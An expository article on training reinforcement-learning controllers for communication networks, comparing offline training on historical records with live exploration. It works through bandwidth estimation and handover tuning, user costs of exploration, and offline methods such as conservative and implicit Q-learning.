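# Moving Reinforcement Learning from Historical Data to Live Network Control: Risks and Safeguards

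## How a learned controller runs a network, and why it is first trained on records

Communication networks depend on constant automatic decisions, such as how fast a video call should send its data, how much power an antenna should use, and when a moving phone should switch from one cell to the next. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead takes actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually adjusts its own rule to improve its scores. Controllers made this way already run in some video-calling software and some mobile networks. Their training often starts away from live users, on stored records of how an older controller behaved. Moving from those records to control of real traffic takes several steps, and a controller can fail at each of them.

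### The control loop

At each step, the controller receives measurements of the network and picks an action. Shortly afterward, it receives a reward, which is a number that scores how the network responded. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions, and here it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

The adding up matters, because an action that pays now can cost more later. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of learned control in mobile networks, give the standard objective:

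J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy and sₜ is the state at step t, meaning everything about the network that affects what happens next. The action is aₜ and the reward is r. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return, and E is its average over the randomness of traffic and radio conditions.

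Suppose the reward is the picture quality of a call on a scale from 1 to 5, and γ is 0.9. Sending faster gives 4.5 now, but it fills a queue somewhere along the path, so the next two steps give 2 each. The return is 4.5 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 7.92. Holding steady gives 4 at each step, for a return of 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84. A controller that maximised only the next reward would send faster and get the lower return.

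Discount factors used in practice tend to be closer to 1. *ACM MMSys 2024 Bandwidth Estimation in Real Time Communications Challenge* (Khairy, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that Microsoft ran for learned controllers of video calls. The contest's baseline model used a discount factor of 0.99. At that value, with a decision every 60 milliseconds, a reward 69 steps away (about four seconds) counts half as much as an immediate one.

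The state in the formula is somewhat idealised, because no network controller can see it in full. A laptop in a video call can measure only the timing and losses of its own packets, not the capacity of the narrowest link on the path or how much other traffic is sharing it. In a mobile network, as Lu and colleagues point out, measurements reach the controller sampled, averaged and late. The controller therefore works from an observation, which is a partial view of the state. The usual remedy is to include some history in the observation. In Microsoft's contest, it held 15 packet statistics, each calculated over the five latest windows of 60 milliseconds and the five latest of 600, which makes 150 numbers. Two quite different network conditions can still produce nearly the same 150 numbers, and a policy that has no other information will treat them alike.

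### What the controllers decide, and how often

Mobile operators have a standard place to put such programs. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and antennas that connect phones to the rest of the network. The Open RAN (O-RAN) specifications divide the base station into separate parts with published interfaces, and they add a host for control software, the RAN intelligent controller, in two versions. One sits near the base stations and runs programs known as xApps. The other sits in the operator's central management system and runs rApps, which work more slowly and on more heavily averaged data. Researchers have also proposed dApps, small programs inside the base station itself, though the specifications do not yet treat these as a standard tier. The division in Lu and colleagues looks like this:

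| Program | Where it runs | Time per loop | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dApp (proposed) | Inside the base station | Under 10 ms | Which phone transmits next; where to point a beam |
| xApp | Network edge or regional cloud | 10 ms to 1 s | Handovers, shares of radio capacity, steering of traffic |
| rApp | Central management system | Over 1 s | Long-term capacity planning, service guarantees, guidance for xApps |

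Some decisions, such as putting lightly used radio equipment to sleep to save energy, are made over minutes or hours. Control loops in the core, which handles sessions and subscriber mobility, are typically about ten times longer than those that share out radio resources, according to Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks*.

Slow controllers often work by adjusting fast ones. An xApp cannot keep up with a scheduler that assigns radio capacity about every millisecond, so xDiff, one design in the survey, sends the scheduler a preference between −1 and 1 for each combination of phone and slice of spectrum. The scheduler takes these preferences into account when it assigns capacity. Some controllers that matter a good deal to users run outside the RAN, in an application on the user's own device.

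### A fast controller and a slow one

Bandwidth estimation in a video call is an example of the fast kind. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes the estimator that Microsoft built for Teams. The receiving device estimates the path's unused capacity from the packets it receives and returns that figure to the sender, whose audio and video encoders use it as their target rate. This happens every 60 milliseconds, and the neural network typically takes about 0.6 milliseconds of that. The action is a single number, in bits per second. If it is too high, the sender overloads the link and the video freezes or speech is garbled, while a number that is too low makes the picture worse than the link could have carried.

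The reward is a proxy for quality of experience (QoE), which is how good the service seems to its user. The Microsoft team trained models on people's ratings of sound and picture, and the reward is a weighted average of the two predicted scores. The records show the behaviour of the incumbent controller, the one already in service. It was a rule-based estimator built on a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements.

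The slow example concerns the boundary between two mobile cells. A phone asks to change cells once the new cell's signal has been stronger than the old one's by a certain margin for a certain time. Part of that margin is the same everywhere, and operators tune another part, the cell individual offset, for each pair of cells to suit local conditions. Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, studied this tuning at Ericsson in a detailed simulator, with a common margin of 4 decibels (dB). At an offset of 0 dB, the new cell must be more than 4 dB stronger, and at −3 dB, it must be more than 1 dB stronger. If the offset is too low, phones switch early and either lose the connection or soon return to the old cell, which engineers call a ping-pong. If it is too high, phones stay on a fading cell until the link drops.

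The existing controller is a simple rule that counts problems from early and late handovers, weights them by seriousness, and divides the difference by the total number of handovers. For example, if 1,000 handovers produce a weighted early total of 40 and a weighted late total of 15, the result is 2.5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the rule raises the offset by 1 dB. The learned controller can also raise the offset by 1 dB, lower it by 1 dB, or leave it unchanged, and must keep it between −8 and +8 dB. Its observation consists of the current offset and ten counts of successes and various failures, and its reward rises as the rate of problems falls.

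Each simulated scenario covered 300 seconds of network time, with one decision about the offset. In a live network, an offset stays fixed for tens of minutes because it takes that long to collect enough handovers to judge it. The 300-second interval is therefore shorter than is realistic and serves only as an illustration. Even at that rate, the bandwidth estimator makes 5,000 decisions for every one about the offset.

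| | Bandwidth estimate | Handover offset |
|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 60 ms | 300 s for illustration; tens of minutes in service |
| Reversing an action | The next estimate replaces it, though a freeze has already happened | 1 dB per step; from one end of the range to the other takes 16 steps, or 80 minutes at 300 s each |
| Users whom one action affects | Those in one call | Everyone crossing that boundary, out of about 600 users on three cells in the simulation at full load |
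| Time for a person to step in | None; 1,000 decisions go by in a minute | Minutes, enough to check each change beforehand |

Neither controller is clearly safer. A single bad bandwidth estimate does little damage, and only briefly. But the same neural network runs on many devices, so a systematic fault affects every call that triggers it before anyone can react. A bad offset affects only one boundary and gives an engineer time to notice, but the evidence builds slowly, and phones keep losing their connections there in the meantime. Alizadeh and colleagues chose the 1 dB step to avoid sudden disturbance, but it also slows the controller's recovery from a mistake. An engineer could still reset the value by hand.

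### Learning from records, from live traffic, or both

In online reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the results of its own actions as it acts. This requires exploration, which means taking actions the policy does not currently rate best to find out what they do. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without taking new actions. Offline-to-online learning trains a policy on records first, then continues training it on the results of its own live actions.

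Many online methods also reuse old records, but unlike offline methods, they keep collecting new results. If an online learner overrates an action, it will eventually take that action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't correct its estimate this way.

Despite that drawback, training starts offline mostly because the records already exist. Operators routinely collect performance figures along with the settings in force at the time, and Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, note that these fall naturally into the sequence of states, actions and rewards that training requires. Video-calling companies keep similar logs for debugging, and Microsoft's team had about a million call traces. Exploring on live calls would also mean deliberately making some of them worse. Collecting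 records puts no untested action on the network, because the existing controller made every decision in them.

Slow controllers also take a long time to train on a live network. Reinforcement learning usually takes thousands of steps. At half an hour per step, 5,000 steps on one pair of cells would take 104 days, which is consistent with the "several months" that Alizadeh and colleagues expect of live training. Operators can instead collect records from many cells in parallel and reuse them. For example, the Ericsson team used the data it already had to train a second policy with an added penalty for large offsets.

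The older alternative to training on records is training in a simulator. Ericsson reports two live deployments that began in simulators or emulators, one raising download speeds by 12% in an operator's network and the other cutting transmission power by 20%. These are the vendor's own figures, published with little supporting detail. Accurate simulators are slow, and the one in the handover study needed several hours of computing for 300 seconds of network time. A simplified simulator can produce a policy that doesn't suit the real network.

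Records of a mediocre controller can be used to train a better one. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives persuasive evidence of this from Google Congestion Control, a widely used rule-based controller for video calls. In the paper's traces, the controller generally made the right adjustment, but late. After one drop in capacity it took 3 seconds to slow down, and after one recovery it took 40 seconds to speed up again. Moving its decisions to better moments, without introducing new sending rates, raised average bitrates by 19% and cut freezes by 80%. A live controller lacks the hindsight used to rearrange the logs, but the result shows that the useful actions were already in them.

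### What the records leave out

The main difficulty with training on records is that they omit the actions the existing controller didn't take. A rule-based controller does much the same thing each time it is in the same situation. Google's controller, for example, cuts the rate by 15% in its "decrease" mode, so its logs contain no evidence of what a cut of 5% or 40% would have done at those moments. The training algorithm must still estimate the value of those options, and Helson and colleagues warn that its estimates can be inaccurate for actions that rarely or never appear in the records. Overestimates do the most harm because training pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value.

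Coverage is the extent to which the records contain the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. Researchers can increase it by collecting varied data. For Microsoft's contest, Khairy and colleagues ran 18,859 test calls under six different bandwidth estimators, then added 9,405 calls over emulated links with randomly varying capacity and loss. The Ericsson handover data included records from policies that moved the offset at random or always in one direction. An operator with a single controller in service has no comparably varied data and would be reluctant to generate it on a live network.

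Even good coverage does not guarantee a good policy. When trained on the full data set, one of the two offline methods in the handover study scored 10.3% below the incumbent rule, even though it was tested under the same traffic loads and speeds as in training. Alizadeh and colleagues traced this to simulated runs that looked flawless, possibly only because 300 seconds was too short for failures to show up. After they removed those runs by hand, the method scored 0.2% above the rule. The other method scored 1.2% above the rule without this cleaning.

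An operator can freeze a policy before release so that it stops learning and exploring. This removes the risk from exploring, which comes from actions taken in order to learn. The risk from acting remains for as long as the policy controls any part of the network, because its best guess can be wrong.

Imagine that on a certain type of mobile link the incumbent never estimated more than 2 megabits per second. The new policy, frozen, estimates 4 because training rated that value best, not as an experiment. The sender speeds up, a queue builds, and delay climbs to levels that rarely occur in the records. The next estimate then rests on an observation unlike anything in training, and it may be worse than the last. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training records and those met in service. Here the policy's own action caused it, but it can also come from outside,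 with a new generation of phones or a change in how traffic is routed. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises most earlier work on offline-trained estimators for overlooking such shifts at deployment. Only a trial can show what an untried action does, and on a live network the users suffer if it goes badly.

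## What trial and error on live traffic costs users

An online learner runs such trials deliberately and all the time. In the simplest method, the program makes each decision by taking the action it rates best with probability 1 − ε (epsilon) and a random one with probability ε. Designers usually start ε high and lower it as the program learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Optimization and Control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this method on a real 4G base station in a laboratory at AT&T. They started ε at 1, so every action was random at first, and lowered it to 0.1.

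The other common method puts the randomness into the policy itself. The policy gives each action a probability, and training adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which is larger when those probabilities are more evenly spread. For a single decision, the policy that earns the most reward plus α times entropy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward / α). With α at 0.5, it picks an action rated one point below the best about 7 times less often than the best, and one rated two points below about 55 times less often. A random draw under ε ignores these ratings. But the entropy method tries bad actions less often only if the estimates are roughly right, and early in training they aren't. Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization with Mixture Datasets*, describe exploration at that stage as almost random, with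 users getting poor service while the program gathers information.

### A random choice every 1.2 seconds

A bandwidth estimator that decides every 60 milliseconds and explores at ε = 5% makes a random choice every 1.2 seconds on average. In a half-hour call, that is 1,500 random choices out of 30,000. At the same exploration rate, a handover controller that sets one offset per cell every 300 seconds makes about 14 random choices a day per cell, or 14,400 across 1,000 cells. At a more realistic interval of half an hour, the total falls to 2,400, but each choice lasts six times as long. Either way, each cell spends about 72 minutes of the day under a random choice. With only three actions available, a third of these choices on average will match what the policy would have done anyway.

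A random choice can do harm for much longer than it lasts. Suppose a link carries 1 megabit per second (Mbps), the sender's estimate is 0.9 Mbps, and a random choice raises it to 2.5 Mbps for one 60-millisecond step. If the sender immediately sends at that rate, it puts 90 kilobits more onto the link than the link can carry in that time, and packets that arrive behind this excess wait an extra 90 milliseconds. When the sender returns to 0.9 Mbps, the queue drains at only 0.1 Mbps, so it takes 0.9 seconds to clear. This is fifteen times as long as the random choice lasted and not much shorter than the average gap between random choices.

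### What online training did to test calls

To compare with Mowgli, their method of training from logs, Agarwal and colleagues trained an online learner with an entropy bonus and recorded how its trial and error affected call quality. Thirty machines stood in for users. The first policy had random weights. In each round, a server sent the latest policy to all thirty machines, and each ran a one-minute video call over an emulated link that replayed capacity recorded on real networks. The server then updated the policy from the results before the next round.

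62% of the calls had a lower average bitrate than with Google's rule-based controller. The largest drop was 1.9 Mbps, which must have occurred on one of the faster links because the average call ran at only 1.03 Mbps. Video froze more in 43% of calls, and the freeze rate rose by as much as 79%.

All this happened with a fallback in place. The team had copied it from *OnRL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a system built for a live video service. The fallback checks whether packets are taking longer and longer to arrive, which suggests a queue is building. It keeps a weighted sum of recent changes in delay, in which the newest counts half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. When the sum passes a threshold, Google's controller takes over until the delay stops growing.

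This detector misses most of the failures. If the policy sends 0.5 Mbps over a link that could carry 3 Mbps, there is no queue and no loss, so nothing triggers the fallback, and the caller has a needlessly blurred picture for the whole call. Agarwal and colleagues also observed policies that flipped between low and high bitrates or raised the bitrate too aggressively. The fallback acted only after a queue had formed and the damage was severe.

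A test by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran their learner on the same one-hour trace with and without the fallback. The fallback reduced the stall rate from 2.30% to 0.99%, while the bitrate fell from 0.96 to 0.93 Mbps. It switched to Google's controller 17 times, for a total of 28 seconds. So a fallback can prevent a good share of stalls, the problem it detects, but it doesn't help calls that send too little data.

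The 62% figure comes from a laboratory run with a random start, by a team with a rival method to promote. An operator who began with a competent policy would probably do less damage. But the figure covers only one course of training. Developers usually train many versions before they settle on a design, and if they train on live calls, users suffer the damage each time.

### Harm that an average hides

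A learner could lower the average stall rate while making some calls barely usable. For example, if 1,000 calls each stall 2% of the time, and the learner cuts this to 1.5% for 990 of them but raises it to 40% for the other ten, the average still falls to about 1.9%.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Loki* (2021), by several members of the OnRL team, reports that "occasional catastrophic events" hold back learned video controllers, and attributes them to built-in exploration. *Toward Optimal Live Video Streaming QoE* (2024), which describes Loki's successor, gives the same explanation. Loki's team still trained it on live traffic, but combined the learner with a rule-based controller inside one neural network. Its 95th-percentile stall rate, which reflects the bad sessions, was 26% to 44% lower than the alternatives'.

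Trial and error also harms people who aren't part of the experiment. In the earlier example, the extra 90 milliseconds delays everything that shares the queue, including a neighbour's call or a game in the next room. The learner's reward covers only its own call, so it doesn't penalise delays to other traffic. It is unclear how large this effect is in practice, since Agarwal and colleagues ran one call on each emulated link, and Zhang and colleagues logged only their participants' sessions.

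In a mobile network, an exploratory action in one cell can harm users in neighbouring cells through radio interference. In the model that Yang and colleagues use, a phone receives the signal from its own access point plus interference from all the others. Its data rate per unit of spectrum is log₂(1 + S/(I + N)), where S is the wanted signal, I the interference and N the noise. With S = 10, N = 1 and no interference, the rate is 3.46. If an exploratory action in a neighbouring cell switches on a transmission that adds I = 4, the rate falls to 1.58, less than half. A controller that scores only its own cell does not count this loss. Yang and colleagues train one controller for all the access points, with a reward that adds up the weighted rates of every user, so harm to a neighbour counts against the action, but only after the neighbour has experienced it.

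The AT&T controller chose among five scheduler settings, ranging from equal rates for everyone to the highest throughput for phones with the best signal. Each choice affected every active phone and, where sessions ran long, phones that joined later. Even at its final ε of 0.1, with a decision every minute, the controller would pick a random setting for the whole cell about six times an hour. *OnSlicing* (2021) warns that random exploration breaks the service agreements attached to network slices, which are isolated shares of a network that an operator reserves for particular uses.

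Performance can also collapse suddenly. Chen and colleagues' controller started below the best fixed setting and gradually overtook it, but they warn that the reward can "cliff fall unpredictably" during training. One reason is that the policy uses the same neural network weights in every situation, so an update based on this afternoon's traffic can spoil its behaviour this evening. These collapses can come long after the early random phase. In a test room with four phones, a collapse wastes a few hours, but Chen and colleagues think it could be catastrophic in a network with millions of customers.

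### The case for learning live

There are still serious arguments for learning on live traffic. Historical records lack the results of untried actions, and simulators can mislead. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 63,508 viewers in which learned video controllers that had looked good in simulators struggled to beat a simple rule. Chen and colleagues had no realistic simulator because the vendor didn't disclose how its scheduler settings worked.

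Live training can still produce a good policy. The online policy that performed so badly while learning in Agarwal and colleagues' testbed had a 90th-percentile freeze rate of 2.41% once trained, compared with 7.09% for Google's controller. Mowgli, which was trained only on logs, had a rate of 2.87%, so learning online added little benefit in that setting.

OnRL is the best-documented attempt with real users. Zhang and colleagues tested their learner for a month in a trial version of Taobao Live, Alibaba's live-video service. They recruited 151 users in 30 cities and collected 543 hours of video. The policy could choose only among 25 bitrates, from 0.1 to 2.5 Mbps. Each user had a separate copy of the policy that learned during their sessions, and a server averaged the copies once a day, so a new user could start from everyone's experience and skip the worst of the random phase. To prevent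 abrupt changes in the policy, the training rule stopped rewarding any update that changed an action's probability by more than 20%. The reward also penalized the policy whenever the fallback took over, which taught it to avoid triggering the fallback.

The actual sending rate also often differed from the target OnRL set, because a video encoder produces bursts of data when the scene changes and very little when the scene is still. When the gap exceeded 0.5 Mbps, OnRL gave that trial's result half its usual weight.

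Each session used the service's default controller for ten minutes and then switched to OnRL. On average, the stall rate fell by 14%, with almost no change in bitrate (1.48 Mbps before, 1.46 after). The breakdown is more interesting:

| Sessions | Stall rate, default controller | Stall rate, OnRL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.04% | 1.75% |
| 4G | 2.14% | 0.67% |
| Wi-Fi | 2.05% | 2.13% |
| Fluctuating networks (37% of sessions) | 8.23% | 2.27% |
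| Stable networks (63% of sessions) | 0.14% | 1.13% |

Most users were on stable networks, and they had eight times as many stalls as before. Zhang and colleagues suspect that exploration overshot the network capacity, which hadn't changed. These users had almost nothing to gain from the trials because the default controller already served them well.

The size of these effects is uncertain, though the direction of the split is easier to trust. The default controller always went first, so it handled the start of every session, when a controller has the least data about the link. A random order would have been fairer. The last two rows are also inconsistent with the first. Weighted by their shares, they give the default controller a stall rate of about 3.1%, not 2.04%.

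Later work has treated OnRL as an exception. Khairy and colleagues attribute its success to tight safeguards and a limited choice of actions, and consider sustained exploration too risky for a service the size of Teams. The evaluation of Loki, which was trained on live traffic, covered 101 million sessions, which suggests that a large service can use such a controller. But that figure doesn't include training sessions, so it doesn't measure how many callers had worse calls because of training.

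### When live exploration is defensible

Live exploration is easiest to defend where users could tolerate even the worst permitted action, because random selection will eventually pick it. The harm should also pass quickly and fall mainly on people who agreed to take part. Bandwidth estimation can nearly meet these conditions if the operator caps the rates, recruits volunteers and starts from a competent policy. Even then, the operator should judge the trial by its worst sessions and by the delay it causes to other traffic, and should keep the existing controller on stable links.

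Current practice is similarly cautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems confine the learner to one narrow component, and that deployment is more common where feedback is frequent. Chen and colleagues suggest ruling out some actions in advance, starting in one region before expanding to the whole network, or freezing the policy after training.

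The handover offset is a much weaker candidate, partly because random exploration yields so little information about it. An operator might want to know how an offset 4 dB above the current one would perform. The controller moves 1 dB at a time, and the policy moves the offset back whenever it chooses the action, so reaching that offset takes four random increases in a row. At ε = 5%, with three actions to draw from, the chance is (0.05/3)⁴, or about one in 13 million. A network of 1,000 cells deciding every 300 seconds would reach it about once every 45 days, after roughly 650,000 random choices. An engineer could instead set that offset by hand at a few boundaries for an evening and count the dropped connections.

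## Training a controller from historical records

Training on records spares users these experiments, but the new policy can learn only from the actions the existing policy took. An engineer should find out what those actions were before training starts.

### Auditing the records

A good first step is to count how often each action occurs in each kind of situation. Imagine 10,000 decisions by the rule-based handover controller, sorted by the imbalance between early and late problems that the rule acts on:

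| Imbalance | Lower the offset | Hold | Raise the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1% | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| −1% to 1% | 0 | 6,100 | 0 |
| Above 1% | 0 | 0 | 2,100 |

The rule is deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same reading in the same way. So although each action occurs at least 1,800 times, no row contains more than one action, and these records can't show what holding the offset would have done at an imbalance of 3%. They do contain a little evidence near the thresholds, because readings of 0.99% and 1.01% describe almost the same traffic but lead to different actions. Logs from cells with other thresholds, or from older versions of the rule, would add more evidence.

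The engineer also needs to list everything the incumbent controller used that is missing from the log. If a missing factor influences both the action and its result, the learner attributes the factor's effect to the action, a problem called confounding. Suppose an old rate controller reads the laptop's Wi-Fi signal strength, which nobody logs. It sends 3 Mbps when the signal is strong and 1 Mbps when it is weak, and each case makes up half of all calls. Video freezes 1% of the time on strong links and 6% on weak ones, so in the log the higher rate seems to reduce freezes. On weak links, though, 3 Mbps would freeze the video 30% of the time. A policy that sent 3 Mbps everywhere would average 15.5%, compared with 3.5% for the old controller.

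More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, and neither do the training methods described below, because both rates occur often enough in the log to look familiar. Delay and loss readings would give the learner some hint of a weak link, but often only after trouble had started. To fix it, the operator has to log the missing reading or vary the rate at random in a few calls. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden factors are a pitfall of training on production logs, and leave inferring them to future work.

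A logged reading is useful only if the engineer includes it in the policy's observation. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the previous bitrate from Mowgli's inputs, its freeze rate rose 3.1-fold.

Averaging also destroys information. If a log holds only 15-minute averages, a single row covers 15,000 decisions by a bandwidth estimator, and no method can link any of them to its result. Less is lost for a handover offset, which stays fixed for tens of minutes anyway. But 30 dropped connections in 15 minutes could be spread evenly or come from one crowded train, and the two cases might call for different offsets. Averages also hide fading, the rapid swings in signal strength as reflected radio waves reinforce or cancel each other, so two records can show the same situation and action with very different rewards.

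### Why an untried action can look best

Many offline methods estimate a quantity called Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the standard way to do this, adjusts each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state. The target uses the learner's own estimate for that state, which is called bootstrapping, so training doesn't have to wait for the full return. But the maximum is over every possible action in s′, including those the incumbent never took there.

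Consider a link in one steady state, with two actions, hold and raise. Hold gives a reward of 1 per step, raise gives 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Holding forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and raising forever is worth 5. The records contain only hold, but the neural network still estimates a value for raise. Suppose that estimate is 12. The target for hold becomes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which is above its true value of 10 despite the plentiful data on hold. The policy chooses raise because its estimated value is higher, and gets a return of 5, half of what the incumbent got.

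The overestimation can get worse because the same weights produce both estimates, so increasing one tends to increase the other. If the estimate for "raise" always stays 2 above the estimate for "hold", they climb until they reach 30 and 28, respectively.

With a discount factor of γ, an error of e added at every step accumulates to e + γe + γ²e + …, which equals e/(1 − γ). An error of 1 per step therefore adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99. If the reward is picture quality on a scale from 1 to 5, this error would make a policy that averages 3 look like one that averages 4.

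This can happen even when the individual estimates aren't biased upwards. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is independently as likely to be 1 too high as 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the maximum is too high by 0.5 on average.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on identical data from a simulated one-legged robot, but only one copy chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. When the offline learner was given a million steps from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert hadn't taken and failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the algorithms of the time on Atari games with records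 from a single policy, which is closer to an operator's situation. Most did worse than that policy.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the problem by lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Their method, usually shortened to CQL, adjusts Q to minimise:

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, recorded action) − target)² ]

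The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, which pulls the estimate for each recorded action towards its target. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it pushes down the highest estimates. Subtracting Q for the recorded action pushes that estimate back up. The weight α sets how much these last two terms matter relative to fitting the targets.

In the two-action example, the bracketed term is 2.13 when hold is estimated at 10 and raise at 12. It falls to 0.02 if training lowers the estimate for raise to 6. Because the records contain no example of raise to keep its estimate high, training lowers it until the policy chooses hold.

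Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will not exceed its true value. This guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single recorded action can still be too high. The proof assumes, for simplicity, that every action has some chance of occurring in every recorded situation. A deterministic incumbent violates that assumption in every row of the table above.

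The method gives up some of the improvement that less conservative training might find. In tests on Mowgli, which uses CQL, Agarwal and colleagues chose an α of 0.01. Two larger settings cut freezes by about 57% but also cut the bitrate by 35% and 72%. Smaller settings raised the bitrate by 6.6% and made freezes 1.8 times as frequent. The training objective doesn't identify the right α, so an operator has to choose it some other way.

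Staying close to the records also works badly when the records are of low quality. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data on two simulated robots and found that CQL's score fell as the share of random data grew. CQL's low estimates can also hinder later learning if the policy continues to train live.

On the benchmarks of Kumar and colleagues, CQL often scored two to three times as high as earlier methods when the data came from several policies. It roughly matched the best earlier method when the data came from one policy, as it does for most operators.

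### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the question of untried actions by never asking for their values. Their method replaces the maximum in the target with V(s′), an estimate of how good the better recorded actions are in that state. Training fits V by minimising a lopsided squared error:

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

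The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the plain average. As τ increases, V rises towards the value of the best recorded action. Suppose the incumbent took two actions equally often in some situation, with values of 6 and 10. V is then 8 at τ = 0.5, 8.8 at τ = 0.7 and 9.6 at τ = 0.9. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

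The next step trains Q towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the randomness of the network, so one lucky outcome doesn't make an action look good. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With β at 1, the action worth 10 gets about 55 times the weight of the action worth 6.

Microsoft trained its Teams bandwidth estimator with this method, which can only choose among actions the records contain. If the incumbent always took one action in a given situation, V equals that action's value at every τ, and the policy can only copy it. Any improvement has to come from similar situations in which the incumbent acted differently. Results also depend on implementation details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports five changes, including a high τ and a different learning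 rate, that each cut the total score by 14% to 17%.

### Imitation penalties and sequence models

A simpler remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the recorded action. This is called a behaviour-cloning penalty, because behaviour cloning means copying recorded actions outright. Suppose the incumbent sent 2 Mbps and the estimated value rises by 3 for every extra megabit per second. If the policy chooses the rate x that maximises 3x − λ(x − 2)², it sends 3 Mbps when λ is 1.5 and 2.1 Mbps when λ is 15. The penalty depends only on the distance from the incumbent's choice, so it restricts the policy just as much when that choice was bad. Fujimoto and colleagues used a stricter version, in which a second network proposes actions that resemble recorded ones, and the policy adjusts them slightly and picks the best.

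Agarwal and colleagues compared two methods of this kind with Google's controller, which had produced the training logs. Pure behaviour cloning lowered the 90th-percentile bitrate by 14.4%. Critic-regularised regression, which imitates recorded actions more strongly when their estimated value is high, lowered it by 8.8% and made freezes slightly more frequent. The second method had worked in earlier research on logs from dozens of controllers, and the team suspects that logs from a single controller are not varied enough.

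Sequence models do not use value estimates. A Decision Transformer takes the last few observations and actions, along with a target for the remaining return, and predicts the action that would come next in a record with that return. An operator sets a high target and applies the predicted actions.

A model that chooses actions to match a target return can choose poorly when high returns come from luck. Suppose action A always earns 5, while action B earns 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. Every record with a return of 10 contains B, so a model given a target of 10 chooses B. These models also have difficulty joining good parts of different records. Critic-guided versions add a value estimate to reduce both problems, but this brings back some of the complexity.

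### Deferring to the incumbent where data is thin

In safe policy improvement over a baseline, the engineer sets a minimum number of times an action must appear in the records for a given situation. If an action appears less often than that, the new policy must take it with the same probability as the incumbent. The remaining probability goes to the best of the well-recorded actions.

Suppose the incumbent raised a setting 40 times, held it 140 times and lowered it 20 times in some situation, and the minimum count is 30. Lowering is too rare to judge, so it keeps its probability of 10%, and the other 90% goes to whichever of raising and holding has the higher estimate. If the estimates are 8 for raising, 7 for holding and 12, a large overestimate, for lowering, Q-learning would carry 12 back into the previous step. This method carries back 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.4.

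*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020), from Ericsson and KTH, applied the method to the downward tilt of mobile antennas. Tilting an antenna further down gives nearby users more capacity but can leave gaps in coverage at the edge of the cell. The simulation had 21 cells and 2,000 users, and the policy could tilt each antenna up or down or leave it alone. The incumbent policy was a rule already used in real networks. With only 100 records, the new policy raised the average reward from −0.219 to −0.151; the best achievable was about −0.141. The average over the worst 5% of runs also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224.

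When the team varied the minimum count with the rule as incumbent, however, performance became very unstable, especially in the worst cell. Vannella and colleagues think this is because the rule is mostly deterministic. An action that the incumbent never takes has a count of zero, and the method also gives it a probability of zero. Any improvement depends on how the software decides which situations are similar enough to count together. The published formula adds up the distances between the current situation and each record with the same action, so the least similar records raise the count most. Unless that is a misprint, it may also have contributed to the instability.

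### Mowgli: the incumbent's decisions, made earlier

Mowgli trains on logs from one incumbent, Google's controller, and can learn to react sooner than that controller does. Google's controller cuts its rate late, so the logs contain both high and low rates under similar congested conditions. The low rates earn better rewards, from which the learner can infer that it should cut the rate at the first signs of congestion. In the same way, it can learn to raise the rate sooner when capacity returns.

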